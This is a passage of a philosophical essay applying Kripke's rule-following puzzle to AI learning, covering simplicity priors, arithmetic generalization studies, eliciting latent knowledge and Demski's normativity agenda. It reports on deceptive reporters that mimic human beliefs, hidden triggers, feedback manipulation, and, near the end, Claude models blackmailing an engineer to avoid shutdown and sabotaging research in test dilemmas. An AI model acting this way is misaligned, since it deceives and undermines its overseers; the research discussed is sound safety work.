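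Martin Kusch objects that talk of biological norms is only a metaphor, because a real norm needs someone to introduce it and to sanction people who break it. Pelland replies that this begs the question, because people who introduce norms must already have intentions, and the origin of intentions is what Millikan set out to explain. His reply is reasonable, but it does not help to choose between functions that differ only for numbers too long to read, because no ancestor's survival depended on sums with such numbers. Millikan can still discard the extra clause because it adds nothing to the explanation, but then she relies on a preference for simpler explanations as well as on evolutionary history.

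Her view also means that examining a brain is not enough to tell which function it computes. A perfect copy of Ana's brain that formed by chance this morning would write 125, but it would not yet have the purpose of adding, because it would have no evolutionary history.

Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics. The alignment researcher Abram Demski devotes one post to the subject in *Pointing at Normativity*, a series about norms and how AI might learn them. A trained network also has a history of selection, because training keeps the changes that improve its score. We might therefore say that the purpose of its parts is whatever they did to improve the score.

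Appealing to purpose works less well for trained models than for the heart. The small models that Barman and colleagues trained on sums of up to 30 digits nearly always failed at 33 digits. If the purpose of the training was addition, these failures are malfunctions. But the training rewarded correct answers only up to 30 digits, so its purpose could equally have been addition only up to that length. Human ratings make the problem worse. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, training teaches a reward model to copy that mistake along with their good judgments. The training history then gives no reason to call copying the mistake a malfunction and copying the good judgments a success.

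### How language models add

Researchers can examine and alter an artificial network far more thoroughly than a living brain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. Some internal pathways estimated the approximate total, while others computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

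The model had presumably learned this explanation from text in which people describe how they add, so its account was poor evidence of the steps it had used. Barman and colleagues' results with Qwen3-32B support the same conclusion. Kripke objected that a remembered instruction can be reinterpreted. With these models there is a simpler problem, because the stated instruction may have nothing to do with how the model got the answer.

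Interpretability researchers can avoid relying on such reports by intervening on the model, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they swapped in the helix for a different number. Interventions provide the kind of evidence Chalmers's definition requires, because they show what the model would have done in a different state. This evidence can support one account of a model's procedure over another.

The answer 95 alone was enough to rule out Kripke's original quus, since 59 is above his limit of 57 and quaddition would have given 5. Looking inside the model is more useful for limits that nobody has tested. A model that added normally up to some large number and then switched to 5 would need a mechanism that responded to the size of the number. Researchers might find that mechanism before any test reached the limit, just as they might find a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on rare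 inputs. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because current methods trace only part of what a model does. And for numbers too long for the model to take in, there is no processing to examine.

Even on inputs a system can handle, its mechanism does not settle which of its answers are mistakes. The weakest of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models got about 2,300 sums wrong, and a complete account of its mechanism would explain those answers in the same way as the right ones. We could then say that the model adds and makes mistakes, or that it computes, without error, another function that differs from addition in those places. We choose the first description because we already know what addition is and want the model to do it. If a model that has learned from Ana which apologies are sincere gives a surprising verdict, studying its circuits may show exactly how the model reached it, but not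 whether Ana would be right to agree.

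## The view that simplicity or naturalness picks out the function

Ana's dispositions, her brain's mechanism and its evolutionary history rule out many functions, but they leave some that differ from addition only on sums she couldn't finish. These functions seem worse candidates than addition because each contains an unnecessary exception. Millikan relied on this thought when she rejected the quoverfly rule. The philosopher David Lewis made it part of a general theory of meaning, in which Ana means addition partly because it is the better candidate.

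### Going on in the same way

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives a naive answer to Kripke that he thinks is correct. On this answer, adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. Nothing in Ana amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. As with Blackburn's reply, the objection is that a quadder also goes on in the same way. Lewis therefore needs a sense in which cases of adding really are alike and cases of quadding are not.

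Lewis bases this view on his theory of natural properties. Some groupings follow real similarities and others are arbitrary, regardless of people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Lewis calls the most basic properties, such as unit charge, perfectly natural, and expects physics to find them. Any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Adding is not perfectly natural, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", because it has to be defined as the sum if the numbers are small, or 5 if they are not.

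Interpreting Ana means assigning her beliefs and desires that make sense of what she does. Lewis argues that fit with her behaviour cannot settle which ones to assign. Suppose she would have the same evidence and do the same things in two possible worlds, but in one of them everything out of her sight is horrible. An interpreter could take the probability and desirability she supposedly assigns to each world and swap them between the worlds. The new interpretation would predict exactly the same behaviour, but it could describe her as longing for the horrible world.

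Lewis rules out such accounts with a presumption in favour of natural contents. Other things being equal, Ana wants a long life, rather than a long life if she was born on any day but Monday and a life that lasts an even number of weeks if she was born on a Monday. Similarly, she means addition by default. She could mean quaddition, but only if she said or thought something that fits addition badly.

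This avoids the finitude problem, because Ana doesn't need a disposition to add enormous numbers. Lewis accepts that she might put such a sum aside and complain that it was too hard. He later used naturalness in a similar way to explain the meanings of sentences too long for ordinary conversation. Conventions fix what shorter sentences mean, and the most natural extension of those conventions gives the meanings of the longer ones.

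### Does naturalness reach arithmetic?

Boghossian doubts that simplicity or naturalness picks out the function a person computes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following, he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions. Physics may show that charge is basic, but it doesn't show that one mathematical function is more natural than another.

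Whether addition or quaddition has the shorter definition depends on the vocabulary. The usual definition of quaddition is longer because it contains "x + y" and then adds a condition, but that definition starts from a vocabulary that includes "+". Lewis noticed the same problem in his work on laws of nature. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. We can then state the whole theory as "Everything is F". Lewis's remedy is to compare theories only in a vocabulary of perfectly natural properties. For arithmetic, we might start from counting and define adding y as counting on y more steps. If the sceptic asks why we started from counting instead of quounting, Lewis can say that counting is more natural, but he can't support this by comparing the lengths of definitions, because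 we have to choose a vocabulary before we can compare them.

Shamik Dasgupta asks a similar question about the value of knowledge. He invents "graturalness", a ranking of properties that puts "grue" above green, and asks why it should be better to learn about natural properties than about gratural ones. (Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then.) One can also ask why meaning should follow naturalness rather than graturalness. Lewis answers that this is part of what having a content consists in, not a discovery about human psychology. He takes it as obvious that our words have fairly definite meanings, and argues that they could not if all properties were equally eligible. That is a good argument for anyone who already rejects Kripke's sceptic, but the sceptic doubts that our words have definite meanings at all.

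Kripke and Wright have a different objection to simplicity, which is that Ana knows straight away that 125 fits what she means by "+", without surveying her past sums and inferring that addition is the simplest explanation of them. Lewis could reply that people can know that a claim is true without knowing what makes it true, just as they can recognize water without knowing any chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people normally have authority about what they mean, but nobody has such authority about the objective structure of the world. Lewis's default helps a little here. Meaning quaddition takes a special thought and meaning addition doesn't, so Ana can usually tell that she has done nothing to mean quaddition. But she still can't tell by reflection that addition is the more natural of the two.

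Naturalness is also less help with words like "sincere". Addition is much simpler than its rivals, but dozens of slightly different standards for a sincere apology may be about equally natural. If so, Lewis's theory implies that Ana's word is indeterminate between those that fit her use equally well. The theory might even favour a very simple standard, such as "an apology followed by better behaviour", over the one she seems to use. Lewis can resist this because fit with use also counts, but he doesn't say how to weigh it against naturalness.

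### Short programs

A program that learns from Ana's notebook can use simplicity to choose its next answer even if Lewis is wrong about meaning. Kripke pointed out that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only once we understand what would make one of them true. If there is a fact about what Ana means, simplicity may be evidence of it. Otherwise, a program that settles on addition will still answer 125, but it won't have discovered anything about her.

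The usual measure of simplicity is description length. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), explain Andrey Kolmogorov's version, in which the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen reference machine. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

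Here are programs for both functions in two small languages. The first has "+" built in. The second has "#", which means quus, and "@", which gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise.

| Built-in operations | Program for plus | Program for quus |
|---|---|---|
| + | `x+y` (3 characters) | `x+y if x<57 and y<57 else 5` (27 characters) |
| # and @ | `x#y if x<57 and y<57 else x@y` (29 characters) | `x#y` (3 characters) |

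In the first language, the program for quus is 24 characters longer than the program for plus. At eight bits a character, the prior makes quus 2^192 (about 6 × 10^57) times less likely than plus. Cleverer programming could shorten the quus program somewhat. Ana's notebook doesn't change the odds, because both programs reproduce every answer in it.

A learner of this kind can still discover a real exception. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes one that learns a grammar and adds a restriction only when it shortens the encoding of the sentences by more than the length of the restriction itself. Suppose Ana had answered 5 to some sums with large numbers. A learner that kept the program for plus would have to list these answers separately, at perhaps eight characters each ("68,57:5;"). After four such answers, the program for quus would be shorter than the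 program for plus together with its list.

The second language reverses the preference, because in it plus is 26 characters longer than quus. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson treats the same problem with "grue" as minor. Someone whose language lacks the word "green" can define it once and reuse the definition, so the choice of language matters less as learning problems get larger. This is reassuring for a system that learns thousands of concepts from a lot of data. With a single function, however, the length of one definition is the whole difference in simplicity between the candidates. If they differ only on sums nobody can do, no data can ever outweigh that difference.

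Kolmogorov responded by fixing a reference machine. Someone can invent a language in which one short command prints an enormous string, but the command becomes long again when they translate it into the reference machine's code. The sceptic can then ask why that machine is the right one. An AI developer can answer that it has worked well so far, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't show that it reveals what Ana means. Christiano's 2012 formalization requires the same choice of machine when it is used to find a simple model of a person. If the model must also separate the person's aims from their mistakes, a no-free-lunch theorem on preferences sets a further limit.

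### Networks that stop adding

Neural networks have no written-down language in which to measure simplicity, so researchers have to find out by experiment which functions a network favours. Barman and colleagues apply an argument from Kripke to such experiments. A model that passes a test on new kinds of input has only matched the rule on another finite set of cases, so the test can't establish that the model has learned the rule.

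Barman and colleagues consider several replies. One is that a network has something like dispositions, since it assigns probabilities to answers it has never had to give, but nothing guarantees that these dispositions continue correctly outside the range that shaped them. Another is that mathematicians can prove that some learners eventually settle on the right hypothesis as examples accumulate. Barman and colleagues object that such proofs assume that words keep the same meaning throughout, which the sceptic disputes. They also expect a model that has the rule but struggles with long numbers to get gradually worse, and one that has learned regularities tied to its training range to fail suddenly.

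The six models trained on addition were Lucie-7B and five smaller ones with about 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Each learned from 50,000 sums, given either as plain text or with a special encoding of the numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model (longest numbers in training) | Plain text, trained lengths | Plain text, 1–2 digits longer | Special encoding, trained lengths | Special encoding, 1–2 digits longer | Special encoding, 3–4 digits longer |
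|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (6 digits) | 30.2% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M (6) | 36.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M (6) | 94.7% | 15.9% | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (15) | 94.4% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (20) | 76.1% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |

The encoding helped a lot just beyond the training range, but accuracy still collapsed within four digits. In Llama-3.2-1B, the encoding made the last digit of the sum much easier to read from the model's internal state (85 per cent accuracy, up from 13), yet the model failed on longer numbers.

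The best remedy was to label each digit with its column. With these labels, Qwen3-0.6B got 34.2 per cent of sums right at three to four digits beyond its training range, while the plain version got none right. The labels don't show how to carry, so the model had to learn that from the examples.

Barman and colleagues tried two other remedies on a simpler question, whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first negative number. This improved its answers on short and medium lists, but accuracy collapsed on long ones. They also trained small networks to write the answer so far after each number, which moved the collapse to longer lists but didn't prevent it.

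### From eggs to ceramics

Barman and colleagues tested abstraction in ten existing models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, using 214 pairs of school word problems based on the GSM8K benchmark. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the general formula, (a − b − c)d. It then applies its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each, which gives $3,485.

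Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when solving the second problem of each pair directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas. With 13-digit quantities, these latter scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still produced the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time.

These last results measure calculation more than abstraction. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B found the right formula, it got 181 right with ordinary numbers and only 90 with huge ones. It did about as badly (45.3 per cent) when it received the same values and solved the problem without a formula. Ana would also get most 13-digit multiplications wrong in her head, but that wouldn't show that she doesn't know what multiplication is.

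The results of a test with explicit geometrical rules are harder to explain away. The models had to decide, for example, whether three points lie on a line, and to show their working. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent of the 500 questions correctly, but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6 per cent. Since the answers were "yes" or "no", many of its other correct answers could have been lucky guesses. When given a step-by-step rule for addition, Qwen3-32B wrote the correct carry about half the time, no better than always writing the same digit. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own written steps.

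### When the training generalizes

Kripke's problem doesn't quite predict the collapse on longer numbers, though Barman and colleagues say it does. The training sums fit addition as well as other functions, so Kripke's argument is compatible with a network that keeps adding correctly however long the numbers get. Whether the network does so depends on which function it tends to learn when several fit the examples.

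Other researchers have built networks that favour addition much more strongly. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish and colleagues, 2024) introduced the column labels that Barman and colleagues adapted. Its networks were trained from scratch on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums. The labels started at a random point in each training example, so training already covered the labels needed for longer numbers. *Position Coupling* (Cho and colleagues, 2024) gave the same label to digits with the same place value in the two numbers and the answer, and its networks generalised from 30 digits in training to 200 in testing.

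These successes show that finite examples are enough when the learner has a suitable bias. But the researchers chose the bias because they knew that the target function was addition and that column position matters for it. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a column label is for judging whether a plan is wise.

Current frontier models can also avoid the problem by writing out a long sum column by column and checking it, or by writing and running a one-line program that gives exact answers for numbers with thousands of digits. Barman and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, and they acknowledge that tools might extend what a model can do. A model that runs `x+y` gets addition from the people who designed the programming language, but it can't get Ana's standard for a sincere apology that way because no one has written a program for it.

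### What the model knows and what a person would say

Quaddition looks contrived, and a simplicity prior in any ordinary language favors addition over it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a choice between two functions that both look reasonable. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could put a fake picture in front of the camera, and a good predictor would have to account for it to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the right answer.

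Two reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" finds the relevant facts in the predictor's internal workings and puts them in human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. If asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
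|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a perfect fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The third case separates them, but people can't label it correctly. In the cases people can label, any mistakes they make favour the human simulator, because it would copy those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues explain how a simplicity prior could favour the simulator, even though the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning and the translator only has to locate human concepts inside the predictor. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes H bits to describe and the translation takes T bits. The prior favours the simulator whenever H is less than T. H stays the same however advanced the predictor becomes, but T could grow if the predictor represents the world in terms further and further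 from ours, such as the positions of individual atoms. An AI system could learn the simulator without any wish to please people. As *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out, the simulator may just be an easier way to find answers than extracting them from the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues looked for other penalties that would favour the translator. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with many different predictors, and developers could penalize that. But a bad reporter could check which predictor it had and give nonsense answers with any other. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for new ideas, considers converting such a reporter into one that works with many predictors. The check could be so scrambled that the conversion would be as hard as building a simulator from scratch, and the scrambled reporter could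 still be simpler than the translator. These worst-case arguments describe situations in which training would produce the wrong reporter, but they don't show that such situations are common.

In imitation-based alignment, the human simulator is close to what the developers want. HCH requires a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would, including when the camera misleads him. A developer who wants both Hugh's judgment and the truth about the diamond wants two different functions, and a system cannot learn the difference between them from examples on which Hugh is right.

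*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's knowledge can be read from its internal state when its answers are wrong. The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 68 + 57 = 225. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt. Because the model's answers to these questions were correct, a probe could learn either to detect the correct answer or to predict what the model was about to say.

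On hard questions in Bob's contexts, the probes' outputs mostly matched the truth. The best method closed 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 81 per cent for addition. Two methods that learned from all the examples without labels closed only 15 and 36 per cent. So at least in these models, the simple pattern the probes found was usually closer to the truth than to the model's output. But the researchers had trained the models on the correct answers, and people could still check the answers to the hard questions. The experiment doesn't cover predictors whose concepts are very unlike ours, for which translation might need the longer program.

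*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes that developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong, and at deployment ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. They would hope that the model extends the trend from weaker to stronger evaluators beyond the best one in its training data. Many functions fit the evaluators in that data but give different results for the ideal one, so the method still depends on which of these functions is simplest for the model.

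## The view that a rule says what a person should answer

A learner with the right bias towards simplicity might continue Ana's sums exactly as she would. Kripke thought that even a perfect forecast of her answers would leave out what she should answer. If Ana means addition by "+", it follows that she should answer 125, but not that she will, because she may be tired, drunk or joking. He called the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive".

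This objection doesn't depend on human limits. Suppose that Ana's dispositions match addition for every pair of numbers, however long, and that her brain contains a flawless adding mechanism. Then one morning she wakes up disposed to answer 5. We can update our description of her dispositions, and the new description will be accurate. But if she is still trying to use "+" as she did yesterday, 5 is a mistake, and the description doesn't explain why. The argument needs two premises:

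1. If Ana means addition by "+", she should answer 125 to "68 + 57".
2. Facts about what she would do, or about what her brain contains, never imply on their own that she should do anything.

If both premises are true, the fact that someone means addition can't consist in facts about their behaviour or brain. Much of the later dispute is about the first premise, because "should" can be read in several ways.

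| Reading of "should" | What follows if Ana means addition by "+" |
|---|---|
| Categorical obligation | She ought to answer 125, whatever she wants |
| Conditional obligation | She ought to answer 125 if she wants to tell the truth, or to keep to her earlier meaning |
| Justification | She has a reason for answering 125 that she can recognize as a reason |
| Mere correctness | 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect |

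### Correctness without commands

The categorical reading is hard to believe. If a thief asks Ana how many coins are in two bags that hold 68 and 57, she may have a good reason to answer 5. She isn't misusing any words, since the lie works only if they keep their usual meaning. Anandi Hattiangadi adds that nobody could fulfil an obligation to apply the word "horse" to every horse. Daniel Whiting replied in 2007 that the rule for "horse" only limits what speakers may call a horse, and that other considerations can outweigh it. This answers both objections, but ordinary honesty already explains why Ana shouldn't tell a customer 5, so it is unclear what a second duty, arising from meaning alone, would add.

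Kripke's wording suggests the conditional reading, because he says what Ana should answer if she intends to accord with her past meaning. But conditional advice can rest on plain facts. "If you want to catch the 8.10 train, you should leave now" is true because of the timetable and the distance to the station. A dispositionalist can likewise say that Ana's dispositions fix what "+" stands for, and that she should answer accordingly because she wants to tell the truth.

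That leaves mere correctness, which Boghossian in 1989 thought was enough to make meaning normative. Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny this. In their view, calling an answer correct only puts it in a category, as a post office does when it classes a parcel as small. The standard for small parcels doesn't oblige anyone to pack less. Similarly, if "+" means addition, then 125 is a true answer and 5 a false one, but whether Ana ought to give true answers depends on her aims or duties.

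Glüer and Wikforss also argue against the idea that people give words and thoughts their content by following rules. To follow a rule, and not just behave in a way that fits it, a person seems to need some attitude towards the rule, such as an intention to obey it. That intention already has content. If its content comes from following another rule, then following that rule requires another such attitude, and so on without end.

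The anti-normativist reply is convincing about obligation, but it leaves Kripke's finitude and error problems in place, because something must still make 125 the correct answer rather than 5. An AI developer can create the obligation by deciding that the system should give correct answers, but that decision doesn't determine which answers are correct.

### Ginsborg's primitive "ought"

Hannah Ginsborg accepts that there is something a person ought to answer, but doesn't think this "ought" comes from obeying a rule. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos and says "40" after "38". The child may be unable to state the rule, and may not have the concept of adding two, but still takes "40" to be the right thing to say after the earlier numbers. A parrot trained to make the same sounds would not take them to be right. Ginsborg calls the child's sense that "40" fits "primitive normativity",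 because it doesn't depend on first knowing which rule the child is following.

On her account, Ana means addition if she is disposed to answer with sums and, as she answers, takes her answers to be appropriate in this primitive way. When the sceptic says that Ana's past use might call for 5, Ana can insist that 125 fits what she did before, without first proving that she meant plus.

Alexander Miller (2019) argues that this account fails. It doesn't adequately answer the finitude problem, since Ana has no sense of what fits a sum she can't take in. He also objects that, on this account, understanding a word doesn't guide its use. Finally, he thinks the account may collapse into one of two older views. If the sense of fittingness adds nothing that can be right or wrong, the account reduces to the dispositional view, and if it does, the account assumes some of the content it was meant to explain.

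In a 2022 paper, Ginsborg defends her approach as a reading of Kripke. Philosophers usually follow Boghossian and read Kripke's "should" as being about saying something true. Ginsborg reads it as being about going on from earlier uses as one ought to. Her reading matches how Kripke sets up the problem, but a wrong answer can also feel fitting to the person who gives it, as 115 does to Ana when she forgets to carry.

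### Learning a standard that nobody can state

The alignment researcher Abram Demski also starts from a child learning to use words. In 2020 he proposed a research agenda on "learning normativity". By normativity he means correct behaviour, roughly what people express with "should". Children hear many mistakes and mostly learn not to treat them as correct, whereas a language model trained only to predict text learns to make typing errors about as often as people do.

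Demski argues that nothing we could hand to a learner defines correct English:

- Known rules don't, because linguists are still trying to find the rules, and those that people can state have exceptions.
- A body of text doesn't, because it contains errors.
- People's judgments come closest, but people can misjudge a sentence and later agree that they were wrong.

Each of these is good evidence about correct usage, but correct usage could differ from any of them. Almost everyone learns it anyway, and some people come to write better than their teachers. Demski wants AI systems to be able to improve on the people they learn from in the same way.

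Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and the standards of fiction vary by genre and reader. A system could be better than people at many writing tasks without getting closer to one ideal. His objection weakens the example more than the agenda, because a learner could have the same difficulty with each of these standards.

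Demski sets three main requirements for such a learner.

**No perfect feedback.** The system should treat every piece of feedback as possibly wrong and be able to reinterpret feedback it has already received. Suppose a system at first interprets everything Ana says literally, and later learns to take into account what she could have said instead. It should then be able to revise what it inferred from her earlier remarks.

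A loss function is the score that training is meant to reduce. If developers can't write one that captures what they want, they can have the system learn it from people. But then they have to specify how it should learn, and if they can't do that either, the system must learn how to learn. Each step seems to help but leaves a new specification problem one level up. Demski wants a system that learns at all the levels together and applies lessons from one level to the others, since nobody could give separate feedback on infinitely many levels.

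**Feedback on the process.** People should be able to object to how a system reached an answer, even when they can't fault the answer. Demski thinks this is the only way to prevent some failures. A system might adopt the hypothesis that human values are whatever people say they are in their feedback. This hypothesis predicts the feedback very well, including feedback the system obtained by manipulating people, so more feedback on answers won't refute it. People have to be able to reject the hypothesis itself. No part of the system can be exempt from such feedback, because an overseer that nobody can correct might have the same fault.

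Deleting bad hypotheses one at a time isn't enough, because it can make similar hypotheses more likely. Suppose a learner gives program A a probability of 50 per cent and programs B and C 25 per cent each, and that B and C begin with the same faulty code. If a developer deletes B, the remaining probabilities must again add up to 100 per cent, so A rises to 67 per cent and C to 33 per cent, even though C contains the code the developer rejected. Demski wants the learner to generalize from the rejection and lower C's probability.

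### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a design based on quantilizers to show that his requirements were not hopeless. A quantilizer is a deliberately mild optimizer. It uses a value function V to score outputs from a source S, which rarely produces anything catastrophic, and picks at random from the top p per cent. If S produces a catastrophic output one time in a million and p is 1, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000, however badly V ranks the outputs. A system that always took the highest-scoring output would have no such limit.

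Somebody still has to choose V, S and p, and Demski has quantilizers choose those as well. His design works with packages that each contain a value function, a source, a percentage and an ordinary output, such as a plan or a piece of text:

1. Take three packages at random from an initial collection.
2. Build a quantilizer with the value function from one, the source from another and the percentage from the third.
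3. Use it to select a new package.
4. Repeat this with the new packages, level after level, until further levels no longer change the mix of packages that comes out.

The user then takes the ordinary output from one of the final packages. A tree with ten levels needs 3^10, or 59,049, initial packages. When people give feedback on any level, the system changes the probabilities it assigns to initial collections.

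Like the equation that defines HCH, this process can have many solutions, and Demski says that lots of them will be crazy. He also admits that the system fails in two ways. First, its method of translating feedback into new probabilities is fixed, so it can't reinterpret feedback as he required. Second, harmful packages in the initial collection could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. Feedback on the final packages can't correct the initial collection. Developers could remove the harmful packages from it by hand, but the system wouldn't learn anything general from that. Demski suggests considering only collections that the process leaves unchanged, but he has no practical way to find them.

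### Is good enough feedback enough?

Rohin Shah, who discussed the agenda in his *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give the feedback it needs, because people thinking about how a system should learn to learn often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also worried that the idealized design collects all its feedback at once, because people give better feedback when they can react to what a system does.

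Shah thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, because a system with a decent notion of being helpful, or of accepting correction, would probably interpret feedback well enough to produce good outcomes. Researchers often assume that people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. Shah suspected that this crude assumption works mainly because it stops a system from trusting any one choice completely. He was more sympathetic to a modest version of Demski's aim, in which the system does as well as the limits of human reasoning allow.

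The discussion also covered HCH, in which a copy can answer questions about values, how to learn values, and how to answer such questions. Demski said that imitation still falls short because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. A commenter proposed that some copies write feedback while others judge how far they endorse it. Demski replied that if we noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, we would have no systematic way to correct it. The commenter had assumed that HCH could correct itself as long as each person had enough time, the tree was deep enough, and ordinary language could express whatever the copies needed to tell one another.

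They may both be right about different flaws. A copy of Ana with an hour to think can spot a bad habit that Ana herself would spot after an hour's thought, but if only her customers would notice the habit, the correction has to come from outside the tree.

### Philosophy done in a human way

Demski's learner looks for a standard that may differ from everything people have said. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers the possibility that some questions have no such standard. Philosophers test a concept against unusual cases, then revise either the general principle or their intuition about the case until the two agree. Carlsmith compares this to what an AI system has to do with inputs unlike its training data.

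One of Carlsmith's examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People's existing moral practices may not settle this, and different ways of refining the same values could lead to different answers. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend those values, but people can still care a great deal about which way an AI system uses, because one of the ways is their own. He therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy, and suggests that teaching it may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

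This approach no longer looks for a fact that makes an answer correct, but it still needs a fact about which way of extending concepts is ours. People have extended their concepts only finitely many times, which means that many methods fit those cases. Carlsmith acknowledges that people often don't understand their own method, that different people may have different ones, and that it can be hard to say whether two philosophers began with different concepts or extended the same concept differently.

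He doesn't think every such difference is dangerous. People already disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and about whether some remark was dishonest, without permanent harm. No one needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith added that strange behaviour on some unfamiliar inputs doesn't imply catastrophic behaviour on the inputs that matter. An image classifier may mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, but we can't infer from that alone how well it will classify the pictures it's actually given.

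Manipulation worries Carlsmith more. A superintelligent system could influence people in ways they don't understand, so it would have to extend the concept of manipulation to cases that nobody can check. He would like to leave delicate philosophical questions until safe AI systems can help with them, but the question of what counts as manipulation may not be able to wait, because people would already be exposed to manipulation by the systems they asked for help. He expects advanced systems to know how humans would extend the concept, and thinks the harder problem is making them act on that knowledge.

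### Teaching reasons as well as cases

If a rule covers more than its examples, telling a learner why the examples are right might help it with new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

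The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. They produced a second set of responses by adding instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. In a third set, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer.

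| Training examples | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | n/a | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning, in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

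The first set of examples closely resembled the test and always showed the right behaviour, but training on it removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Training on the advice, which looked much less like the test, removed far more with a tenth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader, automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

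The content of the advice mattered more than the setting. To make each example, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no such training. Rewriting may have improved the responses in ways besides adding better reasons, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons.

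Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other runs, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave the intended answers more reliably when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

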